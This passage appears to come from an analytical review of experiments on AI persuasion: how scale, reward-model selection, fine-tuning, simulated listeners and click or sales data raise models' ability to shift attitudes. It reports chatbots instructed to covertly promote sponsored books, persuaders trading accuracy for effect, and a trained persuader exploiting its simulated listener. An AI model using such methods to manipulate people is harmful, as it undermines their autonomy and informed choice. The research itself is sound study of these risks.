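where u is what post-training adds to a model's persuasive effect. The last term disappears only if u is unrelated to size. Developers don't publish enough about their methods for anyone to check this, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated scale differed by 3.5 points.

The sizes are partly guesswork. The figure for GPT-4.5, for example, rests on industry insiders' suggestion that OpenAI used about ten times as much computation for it as for GPT-4. Random errors in such estimates tend to flatten the fitted line. These models also span a narrower range of computation, about 360-fold compared with 5,000-fold for the uniformly tuned ones, so differences in post-training affect the line more.

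The two slopes differ by 1.39 points (interval 0.11 to 2.72), which chance would not easily explain. Either scale adds less at the frontier, or developers' post-training has improved the smaller models more than the larger ones. Telling these apart would require an experiment that gives several frontier-sized models the same post-training. The pooled estimate of 1.59 also partly mixes the effects of scale and post-training, because it includes the developers' models.

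### From computation to points a year

A slope per tenfold increase becomes a yearly rate once we know how fast computation grows:

points per year = slope × log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the computation used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. Since log₁₀(5) is about 0.7, a slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation implies a gain of 1.1 points a year, with an interval of 0.7 to 1.5. The slope for uniform post-training implies 1.3 points a year. If computation grew only threefold a year, the 1.1-point gain would fall to about 0.8.

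These amounts are small compared with the effect that leading models already have, which Hackenburg and colleagues estimate at 10.6 points. Doubling that effect through scale alone would take nearly seven tenfold increases in computation, or almost five million times as much. If computation grew fivefold each year, this would take between nine and ten years, and the researchers doubt whether investment can sustain such growth. Detecting a single year's gain would require about 2,900 listeners per model.

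The conversion assumes that the straight line continues beyond the models in the study, the newest of which date from spring 2025. If the line flattens, as results from the smaller models tentatively suggest and the message study's best-fitting curve implies, the rate will be lower. Hackenburg and colleagues also allow that new architectures could increase the effect of scale, which would raise the rate.

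The 1.1-point estimate also assumes that each year's leading model uses more computation than the last, which isn't always true. OpenAI released the March 2025 version of GPT-4o a month after GPT-4.5, though it used an estimated fifth of the computation. A developer may prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run and spend the savings on post-training. The estimate also leaves out better algorithms and data, which could make a newer model more persuasive at the same scale. So 1.1 points is what growing computation would contribute if nothing else changed. A forecast of how fast persuasion scores will rise would also need to include the effects of post-training, algorithms and data.

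### Whether modest gains favour the verification rule

Over the sizes tested, the upper limit on the average gain in persuasion from each tenfold increase in model size was about 2 points. An average gain of 5 points would have contradicted the prediction, because persuasion would have improved quickly without any reward for persuading. A large gain had seemed possible before these experiments, when people in universities and industry speculated that persuasiveness might keep rising rapidly with model size.

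Other explanations also predict modest gains. Hackenburg and colleagues note that performance on many tasks rises only with the logarithm of model size, and on some it falls, so logarithmic returns are weak evidence for anything specific to persuasion. Listeners may also be hard to persuade however good the argument is, in which case all competent persuaders would score about the same.

More fundamentally, these experiments can't isolate the effect of verifiability because neither stage of training rewarded success at the task itself, and the rule is mainly about training that does. Pre-training scored both code and arguments by next-word prediction, and the uniform fine-tuning worked by imitation, so neither stage used unit tests or listeners to judge the output.

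A smaller difference might still appear, because text on the internet contains many mathematics problems followed by their answers, but few arguments followed by a record of whether they changed the reader's mind. Pre-training may therefore teach more about correct mathematics than about successful persuasion. To test this, researchers could give the ten uniformly tuned models a mathematics exam and compare the slope for mathematics with the slope for persuasion. Neither project made this comparison, which would require a common scale for the percentage of correct answers and the shift in attitude.

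The conversation study offers some evidence about how close listeners are to their limit. In Study 1, participants who read a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved by 6.1 points, and those who talked with it moved 2.9 points further. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.5 in Study 3 were 6.9 and 3.6 points. The level at which persuasion flattened in the earlier message study therefore can't be the most that listeners will move, since the same model moved them further in conversation. There could still be a limit somewhat higher, and conversations with the largest models may be approaching it.

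## Experiments that train models on people's responses

If growth in computation adds only about a point a year, faster progress in persuasion must come from something else. Prediction 2 was that training on listeners' responses would add more than scale does, and prediction 3 was that the supply of responses would limit the gains. Two studies trained models on persuasion data and then tested them on people, with conflicting results about which kind of training works.

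### Scoring replies and imitating successes

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods in Study 2 of their conversation project, both using conversations from Study 1. One used the reward model described earlier, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations, to pick the best of the persuading model's 12 candidate replies at each turn. This method, called best-of-k selection, differs from reinforcement learning because it leaves the persuading model's parameters unchanged.

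The other method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the persuading model learned to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations. To select them, the researchers first dropped conversations by the weaker models. They then predicted each remaining listener's final rating from the first rating, the issue and personal details such as age and party, and kept the quarter of conversations in which the final rating exceeded the prediction by the most.

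Study 2 applied these methods, separately and together, to a small and a large open model. The table gives the persuasive effect of each combination in points.

| Model | Neither method | Fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Across the two models, the reward model added 2.32 points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). Fine-tuning added 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), which is not statistically significant.

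The reward model's gain is larger than the 1.83 points associated with a tenfold increase in computation among models tuned the same way. With the reward model, the small Llama model was more persuasive than the large one without it, even though the large one had used about 50 times as much computation in pre-training. The small model with the reward model also did at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 in the same study.

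Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could run highly persuasive AI systems, but their small model relied on a version of GPT-4o to score every candidate reply. GPT-4o may have been able to recognise a good argument before it was trained on listeners' responses. The study had no condition in which an ordinary GPT-4o picked the replies, so some of the 2.32 points could come from GPT-4o's general ability rather than the training data.

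Noise may explain why imitation added so little. Each conversation had only one listener, so a mediocre conversation could look excellent because the listener was in an agreeable mood. The study's standard errors imply that final ratings vary by about 15 points between people, even after adjusting for first ratings. If the true effects of the conversations vary by only 2 points, the top quarter would beat the prediction by about 19 points on average, but only 0.3 of those points would come from better conversations and the rest from luck. A model that imitated these conversations perfectly would then gain 0.3 points, close to the measured 0.26. The 2-point figure is an assumption, so the match is at most suggestive. A reward model is less affected by the same noise because it learns from patterns across many conversations, including failures as well as successes.

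An AI fact-checker scored the models' claims for accuracy. Fine-tuning the models to imitate examples raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, perhaps because most of the examples came from larger models. Using the reward model lowered that share by 2.2 points, as one would expect from a reward that measures only whether ratings change.

However, false claims don't seem to have caused the gain. In a separate condition, the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information. It made more inaccurate claims than when told simply to use facts and evidence, but it was, if anything, slightly less persuasive (by 0.73 points, not significant).

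### Smaller gains on developers' models

The reward model helped leading commercial models much less. Hackenburg and colleagues tested it on three of them in Study 2 and four in Study 3, where it chose from 20 candidate replies at each turn instead of 12. They couldn't fine-tune most of these models because the developers don't release the parameters.

| Model | Study | Without reward model | With reward model | Change |
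|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 (from xAI) | 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

The average gain across both studies was 0.63 points (interval 0.21 to 1.05). If growth in computation adds 1.1 points a year, as estimated earlier, this gain equals about seven months of that growth.

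The results partly fit the suspicion that the reward model was passing on GPT-4o's existing way of rating arguments. The reward model raised the scores of the Llama models, which were less persuasive than GPT-4o, and did little for the August 2024 GPT-4o itself. But in Study 3 it also added about a point to the scores of GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, both of which were more persuasive than the model it was built from. Those gains probably reflect something the reward model learned from listeners.

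Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' own post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, which leaves less variety to select from. If the predicted effects of candidates follow a normal curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87. Halving the spread of predicted effects therefore halves the gain from selection, while going from 12 to 20 candidates raises it by only about 15%. As Rad and colleagues point out for reinforcement learning, no selection method can reward a tactic that none of the candidates uses.

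A last analysis suggests that listeners could move further than most models moved them, which counts against a limit near 12 points. The researchers used a statistical model to predict which combinations of AI model, instruction, training and personal information would persuade best, then examined the 500 conversations with the largest predicted effects. The prediction for each conversation came from other conversations, so the method could not simply select those that had gone well by chance. The average effect in these 500 conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among listeners who had initially opposed the position, it was 26.1 points. The AI's claims were also less accurate in these conversations, with 30% inaccurate compared with 16% overall.

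### Where the 51% and the 27% come from

According to the study's abstract, post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. The 51% figure matches the small Llama model's gain with the reward model alone, which raised its effect from 5.93 to 8.97 points (8.97 / 5.93 = 1.51). In a summary of the study, the Oxford Internet Institute, where two of the researchers work, attributes the 51% to targeted post-training, including both fine-tuning and reward modelling. But the small model gained 53% with both, so the reward model alone is the better match.

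The 51% gain is therefore the reward model's best result, and it came on the model that started with the smallest effect. The same calculation gives a gain of 28% for the large Llama model and 32% for the two Llama models on average. For the developers' models, the gain is about 6%, or 0.63 points on an average of 9.8.

The 27% gain came from changing the instructions a model receives before the conversation, without any training. When told only to be as persuasive as it could, the average model moved listeners by 8.34 points. When told to concentrate on facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.60 points, or 27% more. After adjustment, the difference was 2.29 points (interval 1.84 to 2.75), almost exactly what the reward model added to the Llama models. The other six instructions were less effective than the one about facts and evidence. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral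 values, or to ask about the listener's views at length before arguing, made it less persuasive than the basic instruction did.

Here the researchers, rather than an algorithm, learned from listeners which of the eight instructions worked best. They could tell because each instruction had thousands of listeners. One part of Study 1 had more than 3,100 per instruction, enough to make a 2-point difference almost impossible to miss. Choosing between a few options with this very reliable check increased persuasion about as much as using a reward model that learned from tens of thousands of noisy checks. The two gains can also add up, because the reward model chose between replies that all followed the same instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore regard the reward model's measured effect as a lower bound.

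The instruction to use facts also raised the claim count, the number of fact-checkable statements in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The reward model raised the Llama models' claim count by 1.15, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 points of its 2.32-point effect. Unless claims matter more in the replies that the reward model picks, most of the effect must come from something else.

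### The gap between two versions of GPT-4o

The largest difference that Hackenburg and colleagues attribute to post-training came from OpenAI's post-training, not their own. In Study 3, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version (interval 2.91 to 4.09). That figure pools conversations with and without the reward model. The gap without the reward model was 3.15 points (2.32 to 3.99), which is the better measure of what OpenAI changed.

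The two versions came out less than eight months apart. At the rate estimated for scale, growth in computation over that time would have added about 0.7 points, but the researchers assume that both versions used the same amount of computation. They base their view that post-training can easily outweigh scale mainly on this comparison.

This comparison between the two versions can't show that training for persuasion makes models more persuasive, because OpenAI hasn't published what it did. The gain may come from general improvements, such as following instructions more closely. The newer version responded much more strongly to the instruction to use facts, making more than 25 claims per conversation compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and its lead over the older version was greatest under this instruction. The share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points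 lower than for the older version. Alternatively, OpenAI may have trained the model on some measure of users' reactions, which would be closer to the reward that prediction 2 describes.

If the gain came from users' reactions, it supports the verification rule, because persuasion improved once people's responses became part of the reward. If it came from transfer, it counts against the rule, because persuasion improved by more than 3 points in under eight months without being rewarded directly. Karpathy regards transfer as a weaker route to improvement, but here it would have produced a larger gain than training directly on listeners' responses. Until OpenAI discloses more, the study's largest gain is not evidence for or against the rule.

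### A smaller study with the opposite result

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, also compared imitation with training on ratings, and found that imitation worked and ratings added nothing. Their 835 American participants each read texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state, and rated their agreement before and after each text. The researchers randomly assigned participants to neutral texts, texts by GPT-4 or texts by one of three versions of a small Llama model:

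- a version that had trained on text from conspiracy websites;
- the same model after it had also imitated persuasive arguments;
- that model after further training on pairs of arguments that readers had rated.

This last stage used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other, up to a set margin. Here, the preferred text was the argument after which agreement had risen more.

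The study reports results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Imitating persuasive arguments raised attitude change by d = 0.30 compared with the conspiracy-trained model. Preference optimization added d = 0.03, which was not significant.

The table sets this design beside Study 2 of the conversation project.

| | Conversation project, Study 2 | Text study |
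|---|---|---|
| Format | Conversation, about seven turns on average | Text, read for at least 45 seconds |
| Participants | 27,605 in Britain | 835 in the United States |
| Starting point | Llama models after general conversation training | Small Llama model after training on conspiracy text |
| Examples to imitate | Conversations after which ratings rose unusually far | Arguments from an earlier experiment, whatever their effect |
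| Use of ratings | A reward model chooses between replies | Pairs of arguments adjust the model itself |
| Effect of imitation | 0.26 points (not significant) | d = 0.30 |
| Effect of using ratings | 2.32 points | d = 0.03 (not significant) |

Dalmiere and colleagues' fine-tuning result conflicts with the larger study, although they present it as agreeing with earlier research. On the scale of individual ratings in the conversation project, 0.26 points is a d of about 0.02, and even the top of the interval is below 0.05. Part of the difference arises because averaging each person's change over ten questions reduces random variation, which makes the standard deviation smaller and d larger. If the random variation on each question were independent, a d of 0.30 on the ten-question average would correspond to about 0.1 on a single question, which is still more than the conversation project found.

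The models' starting points may explain the rest of the difference. A model that has just learned to write like a conspiracy website has a lot of room to improve, and practice on ordinary arguments could just restore skills it had before. The study did not test the original Llama model, so it can't show whether imitation made the model more persuasive than the original. In the conversation project, by contrast, the models could already hold a good conversation before they imitated anyone.

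During imitation, the model in this study copied arguments regardless of how readers had reacted to them, so that stage didn't train on people's responses either. Only preference optimization used readers' ratings, and it added nothing measurable. The study is therefore stronger evidence against prediction 2 than its positive headline result suggests.

Noisy labels could explain that. The score for an argument was the rating after reading minus the rating before, apparently for a single reader. Suppose that the true effects of arguments vary by 2 points on a 0–100 scale, and that one reader's change varies by 20 points for other reasons. If one reader moves 40 points more than the reader of a rival argument, the best estimate of the true difference between the arguments is

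40 × 2² / (2² + 20²) ≈ 0.4 points

and the preferred argument is really the better one only about 56% of the time. That is a Youden's index of about 0.1, even for pairs with a very wide gap. Preference optimization aims for the same margin in every pair, so a wrong label pushes the model as hard as a right one, and most of the pushes cancel out.

Other explanations fit the data equally well. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that both stages used the same set of arguments, so the model may already have learned most of what it could from them through imitation. They also note that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Based on their averages, the 95% interval for the effect of preference optimization runs from about d = −0.18 to 0.24, and an effect at the top of that range would equal most of the gain from imitation. They chose between training settings using an AI judge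 that checked whether the output was coherent, not whether it was persuasive.

Some of the study's other results are hard to accept. Texts that GPT-4 wrote to persuade and tailored to each reader had no more effect than neutral ones (d = −0.01), although a short message by GPT-4o moved listeners by 6.1 points in the conversation project. In the group averages, the preference-optimized model is slightly above the one trained by imitation (by 0.007 on the study's scale), but in a supplementary analysis it is well below at a typical starting attitude (by 0.121). The researchers also did not register their plan in advance. The study is therefore weak evidence against the reward model's gains, which come from a registered experiment with more than thirty times as many people.

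### How far the gains support prediction 2

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o and the reward model used with the Llama models both produced large gains from post-training. But imitation added almost nothing in the larger study, and training frontier models on listeners' responses added 0.63 points, less than half of what a tenfold increase in computation would bring.

Prediction 2 therefore holds for models that start as weak persuaders, but the evidence does not confirm it for the strongest ones. Even so, a gain of 0.63 points may be good value for someone who wants a more persuasive system. By the earlier estimate, paying listeners for the reward model's conversations would cost about £100,000, far less than training a leading model with ten times the computation.

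Neither study tried reinforcement learning with new listeners scoring each new attempt. Preference optimization did change the model, but it used ratings of existing arguments. Repeated rounds with new listeners could bring larger gains, or they could teach the model to exploit listeners' politeness. The reward model's effect on lasting beliefs is also unknown, because Hackenburg and colleagues followed up only with listeners from Study 1, before the reward model was built.

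### Whether response data limits the gains

Testing Prediction 3 requires an experiment that varies only the number of responses, and neither study does this. The reward model learned from about six times as many conversations as the fine-tuned models and did far better, but the methods differ too much to attribute the improvement to the amount of data. Study 3 increased the number of candidates from 12 to 20, which added computation but left the training data unchanged. Gains on the developers' models were larger in Study 3, as the GPT-4.5 results from both studies show, but the Study 2 estimates are too imprecise to attribute this to the extra candidates.

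Results on personalization suggest that the limit, if there is one, may be less strict than it could have been. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models details about the listener, through the instructions, the fine-tuning examples or the reward model. On average, this increased persuasion by only 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). Tailoring can help only if different people respond to different arguments, so the small effect implies that people respond in broadly similar ways. If so, one listener's response helps predict how many others will respond, and a developer doesn't need separate data for every kind of person.

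A direct test would train one reward model on all 56,283 conversations and another on half of them, then compare their effects on new listeners. If the extra data increased the effect by half a point, detecting the difference would take about 14,000 listeners for each version, and paying them would cost roughly £50,000. A cheaper first step, requiring no new listeners, would be to check how much better a reward model predicts ratings not used in training as its training set grows. If its accuracy stopped improving well before 56,283 conversations, more data of the same kind would add little, which would count against prediction 3.

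## Simulated listeners and commercial response data as substitute signals

If the supply of human listeners limits how fast AI persuasion improves, a signal that is easier to collect could remove that limit. A developer could have a language model play the listener, or use the clicks and purchases that a company's customers generate anyway. Both signals are fast and plentiful, so they would bring persuasion closer to code in how easily it can be checked. Whether they would make AI better at changing people's attitudes depends on how closely they track those attitudes.

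### Training against a simulated listener

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade an 8-billion-parameter one, which was not itself trained. Their design borrows from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender chooses what to reveal to a rational receiver. The listener rated its position on a claim on a seven-point scale, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", before and after either a single message or three rounds of persuasion. The persuader's reward was the increase in that rating. Training used about 2,700 cases from existing collections of human arguments.

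With a single message, training hardly helped, raising the average gain from −0.01 to 0.03. Over three rounds, it raised the average gain from 0.21 to 0.38, an improvement equivalent to about 3 points on a 0–100 scale. The researchers also tested the trained persuader on two listeners not used in training. The table gives average gains over three rounds, with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 for comparison.

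| Persuader | Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 0.21 | 1.34 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 0.38 | 1.67 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.27 | 1.81 | 1.06 |

The persuaders ranked in the same order with all three listeners, which suggests that the small model learned more than the quirks of one listener. But the amount of persuasion depended heavily on which model was listening. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama listener by 0.23 and the Mistral listener by 1.48, and these figures don't show which listener is more like a person.

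Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate listener in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. They gave Qwen3-14B a hidden profile that set its motives, its trust in the persuader and its type of resistance, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure. In one scenario, the persuader must convince a hospital's chief of critical care to give up a treatment protocol he helped pioneer. The persuader, Qwen3-4B, gets 3 points if the listener accepts, 1 if it accepts on a condition, −1 if it stays undecided and −3 if it rejects. A separate model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the quality of the persuader's strategy.

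A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which turn helped. After every turn, the researchers therefore made a copy of the conversation, put three yes-or-no questions to the listener and threw the copy away. One question was whether the listener had become more open to the proposal. If B is the average probability of "yes" minus that of "no", the extra reward for turn t is

r_t = (B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2

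so a turn that raises B from −0.2 to 0.4 earns 0.3. Nobody could do this with a person, because the questions would become part of the conversation.

On 120 new scenarios, the untrained persuader won full acceptance 5.0% of the time and the trained one 52.5%. A persuader trained without the extra questions reached 35.8%. Liu and colleagues also ran half of the scenarios with two listeners they had not used in training. The trained persuader won full acceptance 75% of the time from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% from Claude Haiku 4.5, more often than any of the untrained models they compared it with.

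Neither project tested its trained persuader on people, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to read transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 persuading the Llama listener and judge whether the listener's reactions were reasonable. Those judgments don't show how the 45 people would have reacted themselves.

Simulation saved less money here than one might expect. The best version of Liu and colleagues' persuader had trained on 3,840 conversations (60 batches of 64). At the earlier estimate of £2.80 each, the same number with people would have cost about £11,000. The greater advantage is that a simulated listener meets Karpathy's condition that practice be resettable. Four attempts at the same scenario all faced the same listener in the same starting state. Four attempts with people would need four listeners, and the differences between the listeners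 would hide most of the difference between the attempts.

### How closely simulated listeners resemble people

People don't all weigh evidence as probability theory recommends. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tested whether language models can imitate the departures that psychologists and economists have described. One of their rules, Grether's model, can be written for a choice between guilt and innocence as

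new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

where the strength of evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty. A perfect reasoner has α = β = 1. Suppose the odds of guilt are 1 to 4, and a piece of evidence is four times more likely if the defendant is guilty. The perfect reasoner moves from a 20% to a 50% probability of guilt. With β at 0.5 the probability rises only to 33%, and with β at 1.5 it rises to 67%.

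Cheng and colleagues tested these rules on historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A model played the court, received the evidence in three instalments and decided after each one whether to convict. Large models shifted in the direction each rule predicts, but by very different amounts. The researchers gave several models the same rule for reacting weakly to evidence and presented the evidence most favourable to the prosecution first. After one instalment, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted in 7% of cases, GPT-5 in 26% and GPT-OSS-120B in 98%. The GPT-5 figure covers only a subset of the cases.

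Small models followed the rules poorly without specific training. Training them to follow the rules cut the average error by 26.5% for parameter values outside the training range. The Llama model's stated probability of guilt was still wrong by 17.5 percentage points on average, down from 23.7.

A model that follows an equation accurately is still a poor stand-in for people if the equation doesn't describe them well. To check against human behaviour, Cheng and colleagues used real verdicts to estimate Grether's parameters for each of 446 court sessions, then gave the parameters to a model. It matched the verdicts more often than a model told to play a judge, with an improvement of about 5 to 9% for the stronger models. Estimating the parameters from the same verdicts may have helped. A verdict is also a decision about a defendant after a trial, which is very different from a change in someone's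 opinion of a policy.

None of these three papers compares the attitude change of simulated listeners with that of people who had the same conversations. The nearest evidence, a 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues that Cheng and You cite, is discouraging. It found that the scores models gave for persuasiveness correlated poorly with human judgements. Today's models are much stronger, so that comparison needs repeating.

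A simulated listener could be useful without being very accurate, because a single human listener is such a poor guide. Take the earlier assumptions that replies differ in their true effects with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that individual ratings vary by 20 points for other reasons. The correlation between a reply's true effect and the average rating from n listeners is then

ρ = 2 / √(2² + 20²/n)

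One person's response correlates with a reply's true effect at only ρ = 0.1. A simulated listener whose scores correlated at 0.3 would be as informative as about 10 people per reply, and one that reached 0.5 would be as informative as about 33. So even with a weak correlation, simulation could be a good way to choose among existing replies. Training is more demanding because it changes the replies, and the correlation may not hold for the new ones.

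### Why training could exploit the simulation

A simulated listener tends to repeat its mistakes because the same model responds to a given feature of a message in much the same way each time. Averaging over more runs therefore doesn't remove these mistakes, though averaging over human listeners does cancel out their random errors. During training, a persuader gets thousands of chances to find a feature that works on the model but wouldn't work on a person.

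Some of these features come from the listener's instructions. Liu and colleagues told their listener to end the conversation if two turns in a row brought nothing new. A persuader can keep the conversation going by adding a new detail every turn, whether or not a real doctor would care about it. The researchers also gave every persuader advice on strategy, such as asking about concerns before arguing, and acknowledge that success partly measures how well a persuader follows this advice.

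Their experiment with the extra questions shows exploitation inside the simulation. Doubling the weight of those questions in the reward raised the persuader's peak acceptance rate in training from 52% to 58%. On new scenarios, the best version trained with the doubled weight won full acceptance only 30% of the time. Between steps 60 and 80, its acceptance rate rose in training but fell from 25.0% to 17.5% on new scenarios.

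This seems to be because the listener's answers and decisions rewarded different tactics. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, was associated with a 16-point higher chance of acceptance but scored lowest of all the tactics on the questions. Asking the listener about its concerns scored highest on the questions but had no significant link to acceptance. A developer who saw only the answers would have reinforced the wrong tactic, even though both the answers and the decisions came from the same model.

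Testing a persuader on new simulated listeners, as both projects did, can catch errors peculiar to one model but not errors that the models share, and they probably share some because they were trained on similar text. Which listeners are hardest to persuade also depends on the model that plays them. When Qwen3-14B played the listeners, those with mixed feelings were the hardest for Liu and colleagues' persuader, with 12.5% accepting. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played them, half of those with mixed feelings accepted, and the hardest were those whose identity was at stake. Some of these figures rest on only eight scenarios, but a persuader trained on one model's simulation of hesitant people might be badly prepared for real ones.

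### Training on advertising clicks

Commercial data avoid this problem because the responses come from people. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes using past clicks to improve a Meta tool that rewrites advertisers' text. Advertisers had often run several texts with the same image and target audience, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict which of two such texts had drawn the higher share of clicks. They then used reinforcement learning to raise a Llama model's score on that reward model, while penalising it for long texts and for moving too far from its original behaviour.

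In a trial from February to April 2024, 34,849 American advertisers randomly received either this model or one trained only to imitate selected advertisements. Advertisers with this model had a 6.7% higher click rate (about 3.3% of views, compared with 3.1%). The standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.7% to 13.2%, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The result is consistent with the larger conversation study, in which a reward model built from people's responses did better than imitation.

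Some of the gain may have come from having more versions of the text rather than better ones. Advertisers with the new model created 18.5% more versions, and Facebook's delivery system favours those that perform best, so the click rate could have risen even if the versions were no better on average.

Clicks aren't an especially reliable signal, but Meta has many of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 3.3% click rate and a 3.1% one, a developer needs about 120,000 views of each text. That is far more than the 3,500 listeners per chatbot in the earlier survey example, but the developer has to pay those listeners, while advertisers pay Meta for the views.

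Even so, the model trained on clicks, while advertisers mostly want purchases. Jiang and colleagues explain that they used clicks because purchases are so rare that they are a much noisier measure. A text that arouses curiosity without selling anything would still earn a high reward. The model also learned from a single batch of old data, so the trial doesn't show whether further rounds of training, using clicks on its own texts, would keep improving it.

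### Choices in an online bookshop

A purchase made while talking with a chatbot could be a more informative signal than a click. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American readers choose an eBook from a catalogue of 5,495. The readers believed they would receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, and others talked with one of five leading models.

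| What the reader used | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The increase from 26.8% to 61.2% came from instructing the models to persuade. Salvi and colleagues did not train the models, so the experiment measures what existing models can do and how strongly that affects choices.

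We can use the same figures to estimate how much a developer could learn from one sale. Suppose a training run compares one customer of the promoting chatbot with one customer of the neutral chatbot, and rewards the chatbot whose customer chose a sponsored book, breaking ties at random. Youden's index is then the difference between the two rates, 0.612 − 0.268, or about 0.34. If we instead compared survey ratings from one listener in a group that persuasion moved by 10 points on average and one listener in a control group, the index would be about 0.28, assuming ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. A choice of book is therefore about as informative as a survey answer, and a shop records it for free.

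Telling two competent persuaders apart is harder than telling persuasion from neutral description. The five models did not differ significantly, but each promoted books to only about 80 readers per condition, so the study could easily have missed a 10-point difference. A large shop could detect much smaller differences.

But a chatbot trained on sales would learn how to sell. When users chose a sponsored book, the models had more often added warnings to their descriptions of the other books or described them flatly. Users also chose sponsored books more often when the recommendations were personalized, whereas tailoring added little to political persuasion in the conversation project. These are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics, but they suggest that making the alternatives less appealing may work better in a shop than making a factual case.

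The choices are also a weak measure of how much readers valued the books. At the end, readers could keep their book or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of real conviction, because readers whom the chatbot had steered were no more likely to give up their choice. But persuasion had a large effect on which book people picked and no detectable effect on whether they preferred a book to a dollar, so training on one of these outcomes might not improve the other.

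### Attitudes and actions can reward different tactics

Political campaigns also have plentiful records, such as signatures and donations. The experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* test whether such records could replace surveys. Across 17,950 responses from British adults, talking with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

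The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, the 95% intervals are wide (about −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8), so a moderate positive correlation remains possible.

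The results for individual instructions are more informative. In the first study, telling the models to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it raised signing by about the same amount as the others (12 points compared with 13). In the second study, providing information changed attitudes more than any of the other seven strategies but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

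One explanation is that the two effects occur in different people. Attitudes moved mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A chatbot trained on signatures would learn to get supporters to act, while one trained on attitudes would learn to inform people who weren't convinced.

Signatures would also be a noisy signal to learn from. Signing rates under the best and worst strategies differed by 7.5 points, so comparing one person from each gives a Youden's index of only 0.075. This is close to the 0.056 for two replies whose effects on attitudes differ by 2 points. A campaign that already talks to millions of people could tolerate this much noise, but it would be improving its ability to collect signatures rather than to change attitudes.

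### Which substitute would change the forecast

Commercial data already justify forecasting faster improvement in commercial persuasion. A platform that records millions of responses can tolerate a noisy reward, and the Facebook trial shows that training on one can work. The forecast doesn't apply to political attitudes, because the tactics that get clicks, sales or signatures may not be the ones that change opinions.

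With an accurate simulated listener, AI's progress at changing attitudes would depend on computing power rather than on how many people a developer pays, which would remove the main reason to expect slow, step-by-step improvement. So far, the evidence shows that models can learn to persuade other models.

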